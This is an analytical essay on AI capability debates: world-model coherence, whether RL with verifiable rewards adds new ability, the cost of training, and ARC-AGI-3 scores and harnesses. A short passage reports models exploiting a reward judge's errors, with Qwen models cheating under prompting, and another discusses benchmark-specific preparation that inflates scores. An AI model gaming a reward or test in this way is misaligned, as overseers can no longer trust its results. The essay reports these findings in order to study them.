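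The orbit study included a small test of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with a number attached to ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The numbers were gravitational forces, but the researchers did not tell the models this. Most of the predictions were poor, although multiplying each number by the square of the planet's distance from the sun would have given nearly the same result every time. All three models had trained on text that explains Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. That is a weakness, since scientists often have to notice that a familiar law explains unfamiliar data, but it differs from not having learned the law.

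The 2026 experiments on grids of fruit also involved general models, which could represent a grid without using it to answer questions. Matsutani and colleagues found that worked examples improved performance even when they came from grids of a different shape. The models must therefore have picked up something more general than the layout of one grid, perhaps that they should use whatever map they had built. Such examples also improved the models' results on Othello, web-browsing tasks and the first two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. But a probe trained on a model's activations with the worked examples present could not read the grid correctly without them, which counts against the idea that a model keeps one fixed representation for every purpose.

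### Training for coherence

If incoherence comes partly from the training data, developers can try to make that data more varied. Li and colleagues, who trained language models to simulate text-based environments, kept failed attempts in their data so that the models would learn from a wider range of behaviour. The taxi results suggest that this is sensible, because the network trained on random routes recovered much more of the street plan than the one trained on perfect routes.

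Another approach changes what the network has to predict. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small networks to predict up to four future tokens at once. Two histories that lead to the same place usually have similar futures, so predicting further ahead should push the network to represent them in the same way. On artificial street maps with 100 intersections, the similarity between representations of journeys with the same next position and destination rose from 0.22 to 0.32, on a scale where identical representations score 1.

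Predicting further ahead also created a new kind of error. Suppose the training data contain only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, a simple network trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the connection from A to D, although neither route includes that step. To discourage such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues added one penalty for differences between the network's predictions of its future activations and the activations it later computed, and another to keep those predictions close to the network's representation of the correct token. Similarity then rose to 0.38.

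Zhong and colleagues report that the method also made networks trained on the Manhattan taxi data more robust. The improvement on the artificial maps is modest, and the networks are too small to show how much the method would help a large language model. Still, the results count against the idea that incoherence is permanent in systems that learn by predicting sequences.

### What would change each side's mind

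Researchers could test current models on an invented town that appears in no training text. They would describe its streets, give a model two different routes to the same corner, and ask which journeys were possible from there. They would also repeat one route several times to measure how often the model contradicts itself by chance. If the two routes produced no more disagreement than the repeated one, sceptics would have little reason to claim that the model treats the corner as two places. If they produced much more, and the difference persisted in better models, defenders would have to accept that the models were giving good answers without a coherent map of the town.

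The researchers could then close a street. A model with one coherent map of the town should change its answers after every affected route, without needing new examples for each. If it changed its answers only after routes similar to those in the examples, that would be evidence that it relies on separate shortcuts.

A fairer version of the orbit test would use an invented universe in which gravity falls with the cube of distance, so that a large model could not pass by recalling Newton's law. If the model worked out the new law from a few orbits and used it to answer questions about collisions or escape speeds, it would have done much of what Vafa and colleagues found their network failed to do. If it predicted the orbits well but gave answers that fitted different laws, the sceptics' account of the small network would apply to the large one too.

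## Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, raises test scores, but researchers disagree about where the gains come from. The sharpening hypothesis is that the base model can already write correct solutions but rarely does, and training makes them common. The discovery hypothesis is that training produces solutions the base model could not have reached.

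If RLVR only sharpens abilities the base model already has, companies will need better pretraining to get beyond them. If it adds new abilities, a model might keep improving wherever a good checker exists, as game-playing programs did when they found strategies in Go that nobody had taught them.

### Counting success over many attempts

To find out what a model can reach, researchers let it attempt each problem many times. They call the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

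pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 per cent but a pass@256 of about 99 per cent (1 − 0.98^256). A model that nearly always fails can therefore score highly on pass@k when k is large.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a base model solves each of them 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves seven every time and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen from 2 to 70 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99 to 70 per cent. The trained model is much more useful, yet it can no longer solve three problems that the base model sometimes solved.

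It is hard to say exactly which solutions a language model cannot produce. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it could write any solution. In practice, a solution it would write once in a billion attempts is out of reach. Discovery therefore has to mean that a solution goes from practically never appearing to sometimes appearing, and the result of any test depends on how many attempts the researchers can run.

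### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

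The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues tracked a model during training. The share of training problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

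They also tested whether the base model could already produce the trained models' solutions. The base model gave these solutions high probabilities, which suggests that it could. But this test covered only two competition problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, which shows that a small model can acquire abilities after pretraining. The result doesn't show whether R1 got those abilities from its far larger base model, its own reinforcement learning, or both.

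### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also find the right answer by luck. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64 per cent of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had a smaller language model judge each attempt's reasoning several times. The base model caught up when only the final answer had to be correct, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems came out after the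 base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

RLVR can improve reasoning even though the checker tests only the answer. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 per cent of the time, sound solutions earn more reward on average, so training makes them more common. But training also rewards faulty solutions that reach the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model eventually answered most of the easier problems correctly nearly every time, though many of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

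Their stricter measure requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so it may fail a base model for leaving out steps that a mathematician could easily fill in. The trained model also showed no advantage on Minerva and little on two easier tests.

Guessing can't explain all of the base models' success either. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that their base model had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems. Guessing probably does inflate the base models' AIME scores at very large k, but Yue and colleagues saw the same reversal in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

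### Training for longer

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. They reported that this training enabled the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's creators, later gave the second version of the ProRL model and its starting model the same 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

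Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses were more than three times as common. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add than in a true base model.

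Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with larger models. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On most mathematics tests, however, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. Training seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve mostly in areas where the base model is weak.

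*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the range narrows early in training and widens later. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order on two mathematics tests, where coverage grew for a while and then fell below its starting level.

 So the pattern described in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* cannot hold for every task.

The number of attempts per problem during training may matter more. A model that solves a problem 0.5 per cent of the time will produce at least one correct answer in only about 8 per cent of groups of 16 attempts, but in about 92 per cent of groups of 512. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempts from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores began to rise again, so at least part of the limit came from the training method.

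*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time, and has a 23 per cent chance of solving it in the next 256 attempts without any training. More convincingly, when the researchers trained only on problems where all eight initial attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

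### Old skills in new combinations

A model can find solutions it almost never found before just by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains RLVR's apparent discoveries this way. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole solution in about 0.08 per cent of attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 95 per cent per step, it will complete the solution in about 36 per cent of attempts.

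The model also has to combine the steps. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned separate functions, such as f and g, without seeing them combined. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute f(g(x)), and they could apply this skill in new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Reinforcement learning taught its models to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if they had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the models did not improve, although they could solve the separate parts.

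Qu offers a plausible explanation for the conflict. In tests on three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, so they received no reward to learn from. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps let them succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. Whether RLVR discovers anything may therefore depend on whether the base model can reach a first correct solution by chance. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments, in which pass@128 improved only when the training tasks were difficult but just within reach.

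Combining skills works in somewhat larger models too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters got 69 per cent of three-part problems right, compared with 40 per cent after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 58 per cent.

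Finding a completely different strategy seems much harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved at the kinds of mathematics they had practised, but their accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a new approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more hopeful result on programming problems that the base model never solved. The model learned nothing from ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, but with a modified training recipe it suddenly began to succeed after a long period of failure.

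Cheng and colleagues looked directly for new strategies by sampling 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training, then using a language model to sort them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the sharpening hypothesis predicts. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the base model's 16. On one programming question, all the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster binary search. However, 16 samples are too few to show that a method is new, because a method that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44 per cent of the time.

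All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the systems behind this year's mathematical results. The companies could run it themselves on recent problems that require proofs in Lean, where guessing is practically useless. If the base model found almost none of the proofs in, say, 10,000 attempts and the trained model often found them, it would be hard to maintain that RLVR only sharpens abilities the base model already has.

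### What a reliable answer is worth

Sharpening can still be a large practical gain. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised the success rate on hard graph-colouring puzzles from 12 to 96 per cent with one attempt, though the original and trained models both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. If a job requires correct answers to five such puzzles, a model that succeeds 96 per cent of the time on each will finish the job 82 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 40,000 tries for a model that succeeds 12 per cent of the time.

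A customer with a good checker could instead run the base model many times and keep the answer that passes. This costs more, but it can find correct answers that the model rarely produces. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training which eliminates those rare answers makes a model less useful for search, even when its first answer improves. But without a checker, nobody can tell which of 256 answers is correct. Reliability is therefore most valuable in jobs that lack a checker, which are also the jobs where RLVR is hardest to apply.

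### When random rewards work

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the model's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. On this test, then, most of the improvement was possible without feedback on which answers were correct.

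The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. One possible reason is that Qwen had seen the older test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards push Qwen2.5 towards recalling stored answers.

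Another explanation is that the training algorithm limits how much one group of solutions can raise a token's probability, typically by at most about a fifth of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Because of this limit, random rewards might strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as Qwen's habit of solving mathematics problems by writing code. Other researchers think this effect is too small to explain the gains.

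Memorised test questions cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found large gains in other models. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and assigned rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A model cannot learn mathematics from random tokens, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

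This means that a higher score does not prove new ability. It also affects the evidence for sharpening, because Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models. A base model that has memorised some of the solutions will look especially strong when it has hundreds of attempts.

But random rewards do not make the checker unnecessary. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares training that only strengthens a model's existing preferences with training that also rewards correct answers. In three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, strengthening preferences alone brought limited gains, while adding rewards for correct answers improved performance much more and made learning more stable. This does not refute the sharpening hypothesis, because a checker may allow training to pick out correct answers that the model already gives, but rarely.

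### What the training costs

Even if RLVR can discover new solutions, it may become too expensive. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RLVR than per hour of pretraining. Even a very long attempt yields at most one bit of information, pass or fail, so the disadvantage grows as tasks get longer.

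The information from each reward may be unusually valuable, because it concerns whether an answer is right, whereas much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns wording. A fixed disadvantage in efficiency would also make every improvement take more computation, but it would not make later improvements harder than earlier ones. Ord's argument is strongest where companies move on to longer tasks, because each reward then takes more computation than the last.

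In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also argues that the gains so far were rapid because reinforcement learning started with so little computing power. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 3.75 per cent of the computing power used for pretraining. DeepSeek could have increased it about 27-fold before it used as much as pretraining. Beyond that point, another tenfold increase would be extremely expensive. This is partly why Ord expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to come from letting models think for longer.

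Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with training. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the computing power spent, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the computing power that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 30 per cent, A is 60 per cent, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours. The score reaches 50 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours and 58.6 per cent after 100,000, but only 59.9 per cent after a million.

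The curve supports Ord's view that returns diminish, and it makes them predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and closely predicted the rest. But it describes one model trained on one set of problems, and the ceiling can move. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports that a larger model overtook the main one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. When the curve flattens, companies can therefore make further gains by improving the model or the method, though not by spending more on the same run.

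The predictions may also be less dependable outside the training domain. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves in 2026 and found that the curves' accuracy varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers Ord differently, arguing that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, so a model that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. It adds that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales. This lack of data weakens both Ord's forecast and confident forecasts of continued rapid progress.

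### Work that no program can check

No program can reliably decide whether a legal argument is persuasive or a treatment plan is wise. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes that models learn to reason from experts' demonstrations instead.

Developers can also replace the program with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for medical advice might give four points for asking about chest pain and three for explaining when to call an ambulance, and take away ten for recommending a dangerous dose. A language model marks each answer against the list, and the total becomes the reward. This replaces one vague judgement with several narrower ones, but the marking model can still be wrong, and the list may leave out what matters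 most.

Some of a judge's errors do little harm. If it accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones at random, good answers still receive far more reward. But if it accepts every answer that sounds confident, training will produce confident answers, whether or not they are good. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the pattern of a judge's errors strongly affects the outcome, and that a model can exploit an error only if it is capable enough to find it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating even after researchers prompted it towards cheating, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

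Models that grade answers make mistakes even in mathematics. The model that Wen and colleagues used sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same solution, so they ran it several times and compared different ways of combining the verdicts. Repetition can reduce random errors, but it can't correct a consistent bias. Grading is likely to be less reliable for essays, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

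Training a model on checkable tasks might also improve its performance on other tasks, which would make a separate judge less important. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve everything else.

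These experiments with mid-sized models suggest that training changes which strategies a model tends to use. Checking every case might help with both algebra and planning, but favouring exact calculation could hurt on a question that calls for a rough estimate. Companies train their largest models on a much wider range of tasks, which may produce more consistent transfer. The argument that RLVR will soon lead to AGI depends on either that kind of transfer or judges that stay reliable as models improve, and the experiments provide neither.

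## Whether these systems can learn something new

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model better at tasks that its developers chose before releasing it. Some of the field's best-known critics, however, think general intelligence is the ability to learn tasks without having been prepared for them. By that standard, a system that outperformed every living mathematician could still lack general intelligence if it needed millions of practice problems to reach that level.

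### Skill and the speed of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet set out this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task if they supply enough practice or build in enough knowledge, so the skill alone tells us little about the system's intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out several weights, a system that reaches the required standard at a task scores

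GD / (P + E).

E is the experience the system needed, and P is the relevant knowledge it started with, which Chollet calls its priors. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the test situations differ from the ones it practised on. Suppose two people with no relevant knowledge reach the same standard at a card game, one after 10 hours and the other after 1,000. The faster learner scores 100 times as high.

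Chollet has long doubted that language models can lead to AGI. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls him saying that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, because money went into language models instead of other approaches.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models have no goal in the world. In his view, predicting the next token changes nothing outside the model, and if a person reacts unexpectedly, the model does not adjust to do better next time. Sutton thinks that building a machine that could learn from experience as well as a squirrel does would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence.

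The complaint about goals is weaker for a model trained by reinforcement learning, which has a goal during training, such as passing a set of tests. But its parameters normally stay fixed after release, so Sutton is still right that the model a customer uses does not learn from its mistakes.

Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that an AI system cannot replace human workers unless it can improve on the job as they do. After spending many hours getting language models to help with his podcast, he found that their work was passable at first but did not improve with feedback. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next. Nobody would play well just from reading the instructions, however good they became.

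A hypothetical example shows how much improvement matters. If a model makes mistakes in 10 per cent of its tasks and does not improve, while a new employee starts at 30 per cent but eliminates a tenth of her remaining mistakes every week, she overtakes the model after 11 weeks. By the end of the year her error rate is about 0.1 per cent, so an employer who chose the model for its lower error rate in the first week would have chosen the worse performer.

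Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a less impressive career than one who did nearly as well after 100 hours. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, had told Patel a month earlier that models lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. He suggested that they need something like sleep, during which people seem to turn the day's events into long-term memories.

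None of these people thinks AGI is impossible. Karpathy put it about a decade away, and Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. Patel thought there was an even chance that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as people do by 2032.

Chollet is mostly concerned with how quickly a system learns, and Patel and Karpathy with whether it keeps what it has learned. These abilities are separate, since someone with severe amnesia might work out a new card game in an hour and forget it overnight. The best-known experiment of 2026 measured learning speed.

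### Games without instructions

Chollet published the first version of his test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, appeared in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winners of that year's competition, who had limited computing power, scored 24 per cent. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run the tests. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent.

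ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has already worked out.

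Twenty-five games are public. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different. ARC Prize tests commercial models on half of them, the semi-private set.

Finishing a level is not enough for a good score. If a person typically needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

S = (h / a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets 25 per cent. One that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent, and the official test stops it at that point. A model that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus on that level, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that plays the first two levels perfectly and gets stuck on the third scores 3/15, or 20 per cent.

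Dividing by *a*, the number of actions, accounts for experience (E in Chollet's formula), because every action is a chance to learn how the game works. The score does not measure P, so it cannot show how much a model learned about similar games before the test. It also ignores how long the model thinks between moves.

People can solve every game in the sense that ARC Prize gave each one to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up do not count. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. A model that matches the baseline therefore does better than a typical member of the public.

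### From half a per cent to full marks

At the March release, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent, which he called both scandalously bad and scandalously good. He noted that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

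They did so sooner. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. By November the best score with the standard harness was 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Both scores probably come from harnesses adapted to the model, since the page's figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 match those models' runs with adapted harnesses.

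Only a few companies' best models can work out a game by playing it, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, scored 2.55 per cent on that test, but 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, in which models work out a rule from examples. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The two tasks evidently require different abilities, which supports Chollet's decision to change the format.

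Astra also played efficiently. With the more favourable harness and its longest thinking time, it beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. A score of 62.7 per cent therefore probably means that Astra played many levels well and failed to complete others, rather than playing them all a little inefficiently.

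### What the harness contributes

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they let a model remember. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model writes its own visible notes, which carry over from one turn to the next, but the harness discards its private reasoning after every action. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps this reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary.

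OpenAI had complained about the standard treatment in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, deleted the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so a model could lose the record of how a level began before finishing it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much output.

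News reports compared the 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Opus 5 was tested on the harder private games. Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost.

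ARC Prize then ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no extra thinking than with the standard harness and maximum thinking. It also notes that a widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, used a different harness for each model. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8, which is still a large improvement in about two months.

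The headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no information about the games. It lets the model retain its earlier reasoning, as a human player can, but this helps only if the reasoning is useful. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings in OpenAI's July experiment and scored 38.3 per cent on easier games. Memory seems necessary for a nearly perfect score, but most of the difference between those two results must come from the model.

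The table contains another hint that memory is what matters. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Some harnesses contain the answers, or much of the work of finding them. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3 per cent on the public games for a harness that the foundation deliberately filled with human know-how. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness with memory and code tools, scored 5.2 per cent in May. A high score with a specialised harness may therefore measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

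Assigning credit is harder when the model builds its own tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs form a world model in the strong sense, since Astra could use them to plan. But the human testers had no computer to program, so this result does not show that the model alone learns as efficiently as they do.

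Opus 5 reportedly scored 99.95 per cent using Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, with little more than file operations, text search and the ability to run scripts. Developers usually report such scores for the public games, so this one may not be comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2 per cent. If the tools made most of the difference, Opus 5 could already work out many games that it failed when it had to keep everything in its notes.

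Measuring efficiency by actions also favours a machine that can think at length between moves. Astra learns from less experience than people do, but it costs far more per game. Averaged over the 55 semi-private games, its 62.7 per cent run cost about 475 dollars a game and its 99.9 per cent run about 342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether the models came prepared

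Developers had half a year to study the public games before Astra's launch. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them by reinforcement learning. The model would then have a large P and therefore need little E, so it would rate much lower under Chollet's formula than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the earlier tests. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, the model's reasoning mentioned green and magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt did not mention colours or ARC. Partly for this reason, the foundation deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This difference makes memorising the answers useless, but practice on thousands of small games could still teach a model what to try first.

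Some independent evidence suggests that preparation matters. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, found that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are what one would expect if Opus 5 had practised the genre, though Ning's test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

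People bring priors too, since most adults have played video games and all have spent years handling objects. Nobody knows how to measure that experience against a training run, so Chollet's formula is hard to use as a measurement, though the idea behind it is clear.

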